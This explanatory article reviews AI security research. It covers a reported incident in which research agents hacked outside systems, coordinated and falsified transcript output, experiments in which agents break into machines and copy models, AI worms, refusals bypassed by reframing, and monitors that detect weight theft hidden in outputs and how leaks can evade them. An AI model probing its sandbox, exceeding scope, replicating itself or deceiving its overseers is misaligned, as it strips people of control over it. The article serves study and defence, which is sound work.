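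The usual precautions assume an attacker with limited time and skill. These agents found previously unknown flaws in commercial software that many companies use. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) pointed to Artifactory release notes that list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. In *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a container specialist at iximiuz Labs was surprised mainly by how good agents already are at finding routes that combine several vulnerabilities, and less by the fact that vulnerabilities can be combined.

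Kovacs reported that Anthropic and Meta models had also hacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside firm, Irregular, had conducted those tests, so the incidents may reflect one firm's methods more than an industry-wide pattern. Still, they make it harder to blame everything on one badly configured server at OpenAI.

The incident differed from an ordinary failure mainly because the agents cooperated. An operator can usually deal with a compromised sandbox by deleting it, but here deleting any one sandbox would have left the other agents with access to nearly everything the group had discovered. An agent near the end of its budget passed its notes to another with the same task. On July 19, agents running on a different model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

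The research model's training was also part of the cause. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded the model for probing its surroundings and for using improvised channels to reach other agents. In preliminary tests after the incident, the scaffold and instructions from OpenAI's Codex product cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the original rate. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, but if the result holds up, the same weights in the same sandbox would have been far less likely to break out with that scaffold and those instructions.

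OpenAI erased the agents' message board when it rebuilt the package server on July 6. Two days later the agents had made a new one by a different method. OpenAI thinks training probably made the model more likely to think of this. Rebuilding the server couldn't remove such a tendency, because it would be stored in the model's weights.

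## Experiments in which agents copy a model to another machine

OpenAI's agents controlled machines at Hugging Face in July, but every command they issued came from a model that OpenAI could switch off. An agent that set up a model on the machines it broke into would not depend on one its developer could switch off. Several research groups have tested whether agents can do this, which they usually call "self-replication". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% within a year, though these models were installing a different company's model rather than copying themselves.

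### What has to be on the new machine

To keep working somewhere else, an agent needs model weights, inference software that loads the weights and answers requests, and hardware with enough memory to run them. It also needs a scaffold, its instructions, and any saved memory the task depends on. What it can reach depends on where its model runs.

| What the agent needs | Agent on a user's machine, with a hosted model | Agent on a machine that also runs an open-weight model |
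|---|---|---|
| Weights | Out of reach at the provider's endpoint | Files on the same disk |
| Inference software | Not the provider's own, but free substitutes are available to download | Already installed |
| Hardware | Only what it can rent, borrow or break into | The same |
| Scaffold | Within reach if it runs locally, as in OpenClaw | Usually within reach |
| Instructions and memory | The prompt, and any memory files stored locally | The same |

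An agent with a hosted model can get nearly everything except the model. It could copy its scaffold to a second machine, along with the key to its owner's account at the provider. This copy would need no special hardware, but the provider would receive its prompts and could refuse to answer them.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, mainly tested open-weight models. Their reason was that if an agent built on OpenAI's o1 copied everything it could reach, shutting down OpenAI's server would stop both the original and the copy.

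### What earlier tests counted as replication

The first evaluations tested component skills. *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, a project page from Pan's team at Fudan University, summarizes some of their results. In 2023, METR found that agents using GPT-4 fell into repetitive loops and made unrealistic plans. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that neither of the Gemini 1.0 models it tested could complete any of its tasks.

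RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, also separately scored the skills of obtaining resources, getting weights out, installing them on new hardware and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues' summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This didn't show that an agent could do all the steps in a row.

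Pan and colleagues tested the whole replication sequence. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent created a running copy that had the same functions and could keep running without the original. Of the 32 systems they tested, 11 succeeded, including some with models small enough to run on a personal computer. But the agents already had access to the target, so they didn't have to break in.

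*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) used a looser standard. It counted creating a new working replica inside a managed cluster (a group of machines controlled by the same software) where the agent already had permission to use the resources. That is closer to starting an extra server at work than to escaping. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the agent to put its weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision.

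### Breaking in and installing a model

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research also required the agent to break into the target machine. Most of their runs used two containers on a server with powerful graphics chips (GPUs). One held the agent, and the other ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers prompted the agent to take control of the second container and set up a model and a scaffold there, and no person helped after that.

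The researchers built four of these targets, each with a different type of flaw, and tried 22 versions of the prompt. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests, even if it didn't attack anything itself.

The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments, but the comparison between models uses far fewer of them. The percentages below exclude runs in which the agent refused the task, and all the runs they cover had the same target.

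| Model controlling the agent | Weights to install | Runs without refusal | Took control of target | Got weights onto target | Working model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
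| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 94% | 81% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.

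The hosted models' success rates rose from 6% to 81% and from 0% to 33%, mostly because the models got better at systems administration, such as moving a very large set of files and getting inference software to run on an unfamiliar machine. Almost none of the improvement came from better hacking. Opus 4 already took control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and got a working model in 2. GPT-5 took control in 45 of 47 runs but never started the model.

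Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (95% confidence interval roughly 65% to 90%). This estimate is imprecise, but the gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4 is much too large to be due to chance.

Leaving out refusals changes the results more for some models than others. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working model in only 15% of all attempts, compared with 73% for Opus 4.6. Excluding refusals is reasonable when measuring ability, and the refusals were not a dependable safeguard. Air and colleagues got past Qwen's refusals by describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation.

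They also say that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4, since both reached 33%, but the two tasks were not equally hard. Qwen3.6-27B was copying its own weights, which are much smaller than the 119-gigabyte model GPT-5.4 had to install. It could also hand the installation to a second agent with a fresh context, while GPT-5.4 did everything in one session.

### The chain across four machines

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented four virtual machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single prompt. The agent took over the American machine, copied its own weights and scaffold there, started the model and passed on the prompt. The new agent did the same to the Finnish machine, and the agent started there did the same to the Indian machine.

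The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each target had a different flaw, and the prompt contained no attack code. The researchers had configured every machine so that the next target appeared under the same name, so the agents didn't have to search the internet for targets. The researchers stopped the experiment when the model in India was running and able to continue the chain.

This shows that a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. Some evidence comes from the larger Qwen3.5-122B, which the researchers tested one link at a time. They saved each successful copy and used it as the starting point for many attempts at the next link. The success rates for the three links were 19%, 9% and 6%. An agent with only one try at each link would complete all three about once in a thousand attempts. But a real agent could keep trying, and each success would add another agent that could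 also try.

### Copying oneself and installing another model

When Qwen3.6-27B took over the machine in Finland, it created a second Qwen3.6-27B with the same scaffold and task. Deleting the earlier machines would not have affected the new agent. This meets Pan and colleagues' definition, and "self-replication" is a fair name for it. The new agent started from the original prompt rather than its predecessor's conversation, so on some views of identity it is a new agent of the same kind, but the distinction matters little for containment.

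When Opus 4.6 succeeded, the target machine ended up with a working copy of Qwen3.5-122B. Opus 4.6's own weights stayed at Anthropic, and Air and colleagues state that models available only through an API cannot transfer their own weights. They had put Qwen's weights on the agent's machine beforehand for it to install. They wanted to estimate how well open-weight models might do once they catch up with the best hosted ones.

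Claude installed a copy of Qwen rather than of itself, so "self-replication" is the wrong word for this. If Anthropic had cut off the agent's access the next day, Claude would have stopped, but Qwen would have kept running. Qwen would also be less capable of making the next copy. Opus 4.6 installed a working model 81% of the time, while a Qwen3.5-122B agent would succeed at the same task about 19% of the time. News coverage can obscure this. The summary of The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* says that agents can "replicate themselves" and that the success rate jumped from 6% to 81%, and a reader who stops there will probably conclude that Claude copied itself.

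In one sense, the hosted agents did copy part of themselves. Some versions of the prompt told the agent to copy its own scaffold to the target and adjust it to use the local model. Someone who thinks of the scaffold as the agent could say that the agent moved and changed models. But most people who worry about Claude replicating are worried about its abilities spreading, and those depend on Claude's weights, which were not copied.

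Pan and colleagues argued that installing an ordinary open-weight model is less serious because that model, on its own, would not go on to copy itself. This reason doesn't entirely apply here, because Air and colleagues had shown that Qwen3.5-122B sometimes could copy itself when given a scaffold and suitable instructions. A hosted model may therefore be able to start a self-replicating model even if it can't replicate itself.

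### Who can stop a copy

Suppose a criminal uses Opus 4.6 to install Qwen on a hospital's GPU server. Until Qwen is running, Anthropic receives the results of each command and can refuse to produce the next one. Once Qwen is running with its own scaffold, suspending the criminal's account doesn't stop it. Alibaba can't stop it either, because it has already published the weights. The hospital or any company that hosts the server can turn it off, but if Qwen has copied itself to a machine with a different owner, that owner has to find and stop the copy.

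Anthropic may still have a record of the installation, including the server's address, which could help the hospital find the copy. If an open-weight model had carried out the original attack, no provider would have had such a record or any control over the model in the first place. The greatest loss of control would occur if a copy of a hosted model's own weights left the developer's servers, because the developer could not monitor or withdraw that copy. None of these experiments showed a hosted model copying its own weights off those servers.

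Not every copy needs to hold the model's weights, either. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) around an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU. They released it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, each with at least one planted weakness. Over 15 seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines.

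On machines with a suitable GPU, the worm installed its own copy of the model. On the others, it installed only the scaffold, which sent prompts to an infected machine that had a GPU. An ordinary hosted agent is split in the same way, except that its inference endpoint is not a hijacked computer. If a defender shut down the GPU machine a scaffold was using, the scaffold could switch to another. If a defender shut down all the GPU machines, the others would still be infected, but the worm would have no model to generate new actions.

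Guan and colleagues also saw the agent rewrite its own code after failed attempts, so they kept every containment measure outside the virtual machines, where the agent couldn't reach it.

Defenders can look for large file transfers, unusual GPU activity and new inference servers. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts argued that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. That may be true on an ordinary office network, but servers that can run a large model are often in places where people routinely move large models, as Air and colleagues point out. Their agents also used several transfer methods and sometimes downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face, in which case monitoring for weights leaving the first machine would not have detected the copying.

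The speed of replication makes this harder. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. That figure, from a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, covers intrusions in general. A model using all of a busy server's GPUs might get noticed sooner, because the server would be slow for its usual users.

### Easy targets and large models

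The targets in the Palisade experiment were much easier to break into than a typical company's servers. Each had one simple flaw, no intrusion detection, and login details stored where the agent could find them after exploiting the flaw. The prompt gave the agent the target's address. The machines also had suitable GPUs and enough disk space, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world, but they didn't test whether an agent could find them.

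The simplicity of the flaws is less reassuring than it was in May, because the agents in the July incident found previously unknown flaws in commercial software and used them against a real company. However, those agents ran on models much stronger than Qwen, and the stronger models are harder to move. In the Live Science article, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate at present because of the resources required.

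Smaller models fit on more machines but make more mistakes. Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No box could hold the whole model, but together the boxes ran it slowly.

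In a separate test, the researchers put an AI worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence.

Together, these two results don't yet amount to a threat to household devices. The model that fitted on the TV boxes in the first test couldn't spread. GLM-5.2 could, but it has around 744 billion parameters and needs a cluster of GPUs or a high-memory workstation, according to Tom's Hardware. At the first test's number of parameters per box, one copy would need about 430 TV boxes.

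Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Passing on memory may also help. When small models left notes for later copies, success at one setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Palisade's agents gave their copies a prompt but no such notes.

Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's own test software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. His points about the setup are fair. They matter a great deal for the forecast, because a small model that matched GLM-5.2 on machines without passwords might still fail on machines with them. They matter less for the finding that GLM-5.2 could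 carry out every step once it had access.

The objection about instructions applies to Palisade's experiment too. Both groups measured what agents can do when someone tells them to spread. That is relevant if the worry is criminals building worms, but we can infer little from it about whether an agent would copy itself unprompted. The evidence on that is mixed. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which saw success on its replication tests rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but observed no spontaneous attempts. Pan and colleagues recorded cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that people planned to shut it down and copied itself without an explicit instruction, though in a scenario designed to test for this.

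## Detecting weight theft through an inference server's answers

In the copying experiments, a hosted model's own weights never left its developer's servers. A thief who wanted them could try a backup, a training machine or an employee's laptop. The inference endpoint is harder to protect than most of these because it must hold the weights in usable form and also send data to users the provider doesn't know. The provider therefore can't block all outgoing data from the endpoint, as it could with a backup.

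Unlike an agent on a user's laptop, the attacker in this scenario has already taken control of the inference server.

### How long it takes to move the weights

Weights are very large, which helps the defender because they take a long time to copy over a slow connection. Moving *S* bits at *r* bits per second takes *S*/*r* seconds. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief needs 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, the same theft takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, and has to go unnoticed for all of that time.

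Anthropic introduced preliminary egress limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It expected to lower them over time, until a thief would find it very hard to finish before someone noticed. Security systems can also detect a theft in progress from unusual bandwidth use and block the traffic.

Greenblatt had proposed a stricter approach in 2024. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* considers capping the total data that inference servers send out over a model's lifetime. If the cap is smaller than the weights, nobody can steal them through the network, however thoroughly they control the servers. He gave a 25% chance that this could cheaply rule out any theft that doesn't involve a physical break-in, and a 60% chance that compressing and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. He said he was not a security expert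 and was very unsure how much text a leading model would produce.

A tighter cap is possible if answers take up less space. Greenblatt suggested placing a weaker model, one the company could tolerate losing, outside the restricted network. The strong model would then send only what was needed to correct the weaker model's predictions. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests an extreme version in which a small model attempts a problem and then asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the network. On problems that only the larger models could solve at first, this corrected 23% to 72% of the small model's answers on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. However, much of the gain came from asking the questions. On a set of school maths problems, the small model corrected 19% of its answers when it replied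 to its own questions, compared with 23% when the large model replied.

A thief could also compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that they could be shrunk to between a sixteenth and a hundredth of their size, because a thief can spend a long time repairing the model afterwards. Sixteenfold compression would cut the 93 days in the example to about six. The evidence for the higher figures is thin. A 1.5-billion-parameter model compressed about fourteenfold lost only 1.6 points on a general knowledge test, but a 7-billion-parameter model, which was retrained much less, lost 22 points at about tenfold compression. The figures near 100 are based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on full tests of those models.

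### Why ordinary answers are still a way out

An egress limit can't be lower than the traffic customers need. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a November 2025 paper, uses the example of a service that sends out about a terabyte a day. A thief who could use all of that traffic could steal a one-terabyte model in a day without exceeding the limit.

Weights sent as rows of numbers would be easy to spot. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) describes a simple defence, which is to flag text to which another language model assigns a low probability. A more careful thief could use steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. An answer often has more than one reasonable next word, so a compromised server could let the hidden data influence which one it returns, and the answer might still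 read perfectly well.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) models weight theft through a server's answers as a game. A random string of *n* bits stands in for the weights. The attacker's program inside the server sees the string and writes an answer. A checker, called the warden, examines the answer, and the attacker loses if the warden flags it. Otherwise, an accomplice outside receives the answer and must reconstruct every bit of the string.

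A blind guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The paper rates a warden by two numbers: α, the highest chance that it flags an honest answer, and ε, the most any attacker can improve on a blind guess. Both need to be small, since a warden that flagged every answer would stop all theft but make the server unusable.

### Recomputing an answer from its seed

The warden can do better than judge whether text looks natural, because it can work out what the server should have said. At each step, a language model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score, ℓᵢ. In a common method of choosing among them, the server divides each score by the temperature *T*, a setting that controls how varied the output is, and adds a random offset *g*ᵢ. It returns the token with the highest total:

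Y* = the token *i* that maximises ℓᵢ/*T* + *g*ᵢ

The offsets look random, but they come from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the weights, the preceding text and the seed can compute Y*, the token the server should have returned.

The proposed check has four steps.

1. A gateway between the server and its users records each prompt and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and software.

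2. A separate verification server, which has its own trusted copy of the model, picks some of these records at random.

3. It processes the prompt and the answer together in one pass, as in the pre-filling described earlier, and computes Y* at every position, given the text that the user actually received up to that point. One mismatch therefore doesn't throw off everything after it. This also makes checking considerably cheaper than generating the answer.

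4. Where the returned token differs from Y*, the verifier measures how far that token's total fell short. It then estimates the likelihood that an honest server with small rounding errors would have returned it.

Rinberg and colleagues call a token safe if this likelihood is at least a threshold, τ. A token below the threshold counts as suspicious if the model ranked it near the top, and as dangerous otherwise. They added the ranking test because their likelihood estimate was imperfect. For one model, the estimate gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score.

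The check also limits how much an undetected thief can send. If the warden would accept |*A*ₜ| different tokens at position *t*, the thief can convey at most log₂|*A*ₜ| bits there. That is zero bits if one token is acceptable, one bit if two are, and three bits if eight are. A free choice from the whole vocabulary would carry about 16 bits.

The researchers calculated this limit for four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the channel remained usable. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

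Rinberg and colleagues give two different false-alarm rates. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻²%, or one in 10,000. The rate applies to individual tokens, so if errors were independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm at the lower rate, and more than 99% would at the higher rate.

The 200-day estimate also assumes that the weights can't be compressed. With sixteenfold compression, the same theft would take about two weeks. The theft could also take longer than estimated, because the limit assumes that the thief makes perfect use of every acceptable token, which would be difficult in practice. The researchers measured the limit on ordinary prompts, and they acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts for which more tokens are acceptable.

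### Why honest servers disagree

A single mismatch can occur even when nothing is wrong, because recomputation doesn't always give exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, how many chips share the work, and how many other users' requests the server is processing. In mixture-of-experts models, other users' requests can also affect which parts of the model process a token. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen.

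Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 5% of the points in the answers, responses that had been identical until then diverged. With a Llama model on the researchers' own machine, this happened at 0.2% of points.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched when a trusted machine recomputed them. The mismatches can hide small changes. When the researchers accepted results from two generations of Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H200, as normal for Qwen3-30B-A3B, their standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It could detect this change when the verifier and the server used the same hardware and software. Larger changes, such as storing the weights at much lower precision, were easy to detect in both cases.

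A provider therefore has to decide how much variation to accept, and accepting more gives a thief more room to hide stolen data. Anthropic, which runs Claude on three hardware platforms, would probably need a matching verifier for each or a looser check. The same method can also catch ordinary faults. Karvonen and colleagues cite one of Anthropic's 2025 bugs, which stopped the server from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks.

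### Adding up evidence over many answers

Rinberg and colleagues score tokens but leave each provider to decide how to combine the scores. If an alarm goes off at the first dangerous token, honest traffic will eventually trigger it. If the provider waits for strong evidence in a single answer, a patient thief can avoid detection by leaking a little in each one.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a way to accumulate weak evidence. The method resembles a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the server is dishonest. If the server is honest, the bets are fair at best, so the chance that the gambler ever reaches $200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the betting goes on. The provider can check after every answer without increasing that chance. Warr works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the 2025 papers by Rinberg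 and Karvonen.

The monitor has to bet on an event that is rare in honest traffic. Mismatches alone are too common, since 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one. Most of these mismatches came from near-ties between the highest and second-highest totals, so the monitor compares the gap between those totals at each mismatch with seven thresholds, numbered *m* = 0 to 6, the lowest of which is zero.

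For answer *j*, let *A*ⱼ,ₘ be 1 if the answer contains a mismatch where the gap is at least threshold *m*, and 0 otherwise. Let *q*ₘ be a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers do this. After each answer, the monitor multiplies its evidence for that threshold by

*E*ⱼ,ₘ = 1 + λⱼ,ₘ(*A*ⱼ,ₘ − *q*ₘ)

where λⱼ,ₘ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets using earlier answers only. Suppose that *q*ₘ is 0.1 and λⱼ,ₘ is 5. An answer with such a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If honest answers trigger the event exactly 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow on average.

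After *J* answers, the monitor averages the seven products of factors, one for each threshold *m*, to get its total evidence, *M*. It raises an alarm when *M* reaches 1/α. If the estimates *q*ₘ are high enough, the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period is at most α. The researchers set α at 0.005, which gives an alarm threshold of 200. They allowed another 0.005, called γ, for the chance that any of the estimates is too low, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

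For this guarantee to hold, the provider must first measure normal behaviour during a period when it knows the server is honest. For each model, the researchers used 125 honest answers to set the thresholds and another 125 to estimate the rates. The mix of prompts, the model, the hardware and the software must then stay the same. A new chip or a new kind of customer may require recalibration, and if a thief was already active during calibration, the provider would mistake the theft for normal behaviour.

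The researchers tested the monitor on simulated attacks, reshuffling 250 test answers into 1,000 streams for each setting. An attacker who couldn't see the seed leaked 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. An attacker who saw the seed could make the mismatches resemble honest ones while leaking at a lower rate.

| Model | Without the seed: median answers before alarm | With the seed, slowest leak: streams detected | With the seed, fastest leak: streams detected |
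|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The monitor detected the attacker who lacked the seed in every stream and raised no false alarms. A rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token flagged at least 98% of honest streams and missed this attacker every time. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't proposed that rule, so the comparison mainly shows why the choice of rule matters.

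The results for an attacker with the seed are much less reassuring. The slowest leaks carried about 0.01 bits per token and the fastest 0.03 to 0.05. No leak from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 2025 paper's headline result, was detected at any of these rates. Both it and OLMoE are mixture-of-experts models, and their honest answers contained more mismatches where the gap was wide, which made leaks harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

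The fastest undetected leak on Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.0304 bits per token. At that rate, if a service sent out a terabyte of text a day (about four bytes per token) and the thief tampered with all of it, a one-terabyte model would take nearly three years to leak, or about 66 days if compressed sixteenfold. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of the average length in that experiment. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise say that slowing a leak can protect weights but not small secrets.

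How much an attacker can leak therefore depends heavily on where the seed is kept. A provider could choose tokens on an isolated machine, so that the server holding the weights never sees the random offsets. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2% of positions leave a real choice, usually between two tokens. If the attacker can't predict or search for those positions, the leak is limited to roughly 0.02 bits per token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that a seed would stay secret if someone took over the whole server.

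### What the check doesn't cover

The verification server must be trustworthy, and it is another machine that holds the weights. It is easier to isolate than the endpoint because it needs to send out little more than a verdict. The records must also be complete, and the attacker must not be able to predict which ones the verifier will check. In July, OpenAI's agents falsified some of the output that reached their own transcripts, which is a good reason to record answers at the gateway rather than on the suspect server.

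Checking answers after users have received them may be too late. If an attacker controlled 10,000 servers and each leaked a different small part of the weights, the theft could be complete before anyone investigated. A provider could hold each answer until it passed the check and regenerate any that failed, but users would have to wait longer.

A thief can also steal the weights without using the server's answers. Rinberg and colleagues list several other routes, including developers' machines, badly protected shared storage, and side channels such as the timing of a server's replies. An insider with valid credentials could copy the weights to an outside account. Someone who stole an encrypted backup would need only the key, which is small enough to leak through the server's answers. The check also doesn't prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a service's unaltered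 answers.

Brown and colleagues suggest that a provider hide a signature in each copy of the weights. If a stolen copy turned up, the provider could tell when and where it had leaked, regardless of how it was stolen. The signature wouldn't prevent theft, and although it survived ordinary retraining, they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it.

An attacker may not need to take the weights. Greenblatt pointed out that someone who controlled the data centre could run the model there without supervision. He thought this was probably much less bad than losing the weights, but still a serious problem.

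For agents, the most important gap is that the check tests only whether the model produced an output, not whether the output was harmful. The commands used against Hugging Face came from OpenAI's models, so a verifier would have reproduced them and not flagged them. Nor would it flag an ordinary upload command from an agent with authorised access to a weights file. Stopping that upload requires limits on what the agent's execution environment can reach.

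The check also reduces users' privacy. The verifier can't recompute an answer without the prompt, so the provider has to keep prompts and answers at least until it has chosen which ones to check. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under temporary pseudonyms before anyone looks more closely at a user. Staff would then read conversations less often, but the verification server would still process the text.

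## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: remote processing designed to be unreadable by its operator

The check for stolen weights works only if the provider keeps some of its users' prompts. Apple, by contrast, designed its cloud AI service, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), so that Apple itself would be unable to read what people send. It introduced PCC in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone or Mac.

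A model needs readable text, so a request can't stay encrypted all the way through the service, as an iMessage does. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which makes them far too slow for a chat with a large model. Apple and others rely on special hardware instead.

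### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of memory and processing that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). Even an administrator who controls the operating system and hypervisor should be unable to read the TEE's contents.

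The size of the protected region varies. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Recent Nvidia GPUs extend the protection to their own memory. AI services need this because that memory holds the model's weights and key-value cache during inference.

A distant user can't see this isolation, but remote attestation gives them a way to check that it exists. When software starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it, called a measurement, and signs a report of it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The user's device checks the signature and sends its data only if the measurement matches the one it expects. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for an Nvidia GPU. The verifier sends a random number that the GPU must include in its signed report, so that nobody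 can reuse an old report, and then compares the report with reference values from Nvidia.

A matching measurement is useful only if somebody has examined the software it identifies. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, a reference document on attestation, distinguishes trust, which is a choice about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system that can inform the choice. Attestation provides evidence of trustworthiness.

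### One request to Private Cloud Compute

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's software to trace how a Mac handles requests such as summarising a long note. A background program on the Mac decides whether the local model can do the job. In their tests, proofreading stayed on the device and summarising went to the cloud. The Mac didn't show the user where a request was processed, and there was no setting to use only local models.

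The Mac gets permission to use the service in advance. An identity service confirms that the Mac is eligible and gives it a long-lived token, which the Mac exchanges for a batch of one-time tokens. Apple signs the one-time tokens with blind signatures, a method in which the signer can't see what it is signing, so Apple can later recognise a valid token without knowing which device received it.

Next, the Mac asks for servers, which Apple calls nodes, and a load balancer offers a small group of them. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the Mac checks that each node has a valid hardware certificate and that its software measurement matches a release in a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can decrypt it. The request contains the prompt, the choice of model and some settings.

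The encrypted request first goes through a relay run by another company, which hides the Mac's internet address from Apple. A gateway then checks the one-time token. The node decrypts the note, runs the model and sends back the summary.

| Who handles the request | What they can see | What the design hides from them |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Which device wants to use PCC | The requests |
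| Outside relay | The device's internet address | The contents |
| Load balancer and gateway | The one-time token and limited routing details | The prompt and the internet address |
| Node | The prompt and the tokens | The internet address and the account |
| Apple's staff | A fixed set of metrics and log entries | The prompt and the answer |

Nothing sent to the node identifies the note's owner, except possibly the note itself. Apple also intends the random-looking choice of nodes to prevent an attacker who has taken over one machine from steering a particular person's requests to it.

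The node deletes each request after answering it. In case any data remains, the node also regularly recycles the memory that held user data. Each time it restarts, it picks new encryption keys for its disk and discards the old ones, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. The node has no general logging program and no remote shell, so engineers can't log in even during an outage. Apple's engineers therefore can't do the kind of debugging that Anthropic's engineers once did inside customers' containers.

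### What outsiders can check

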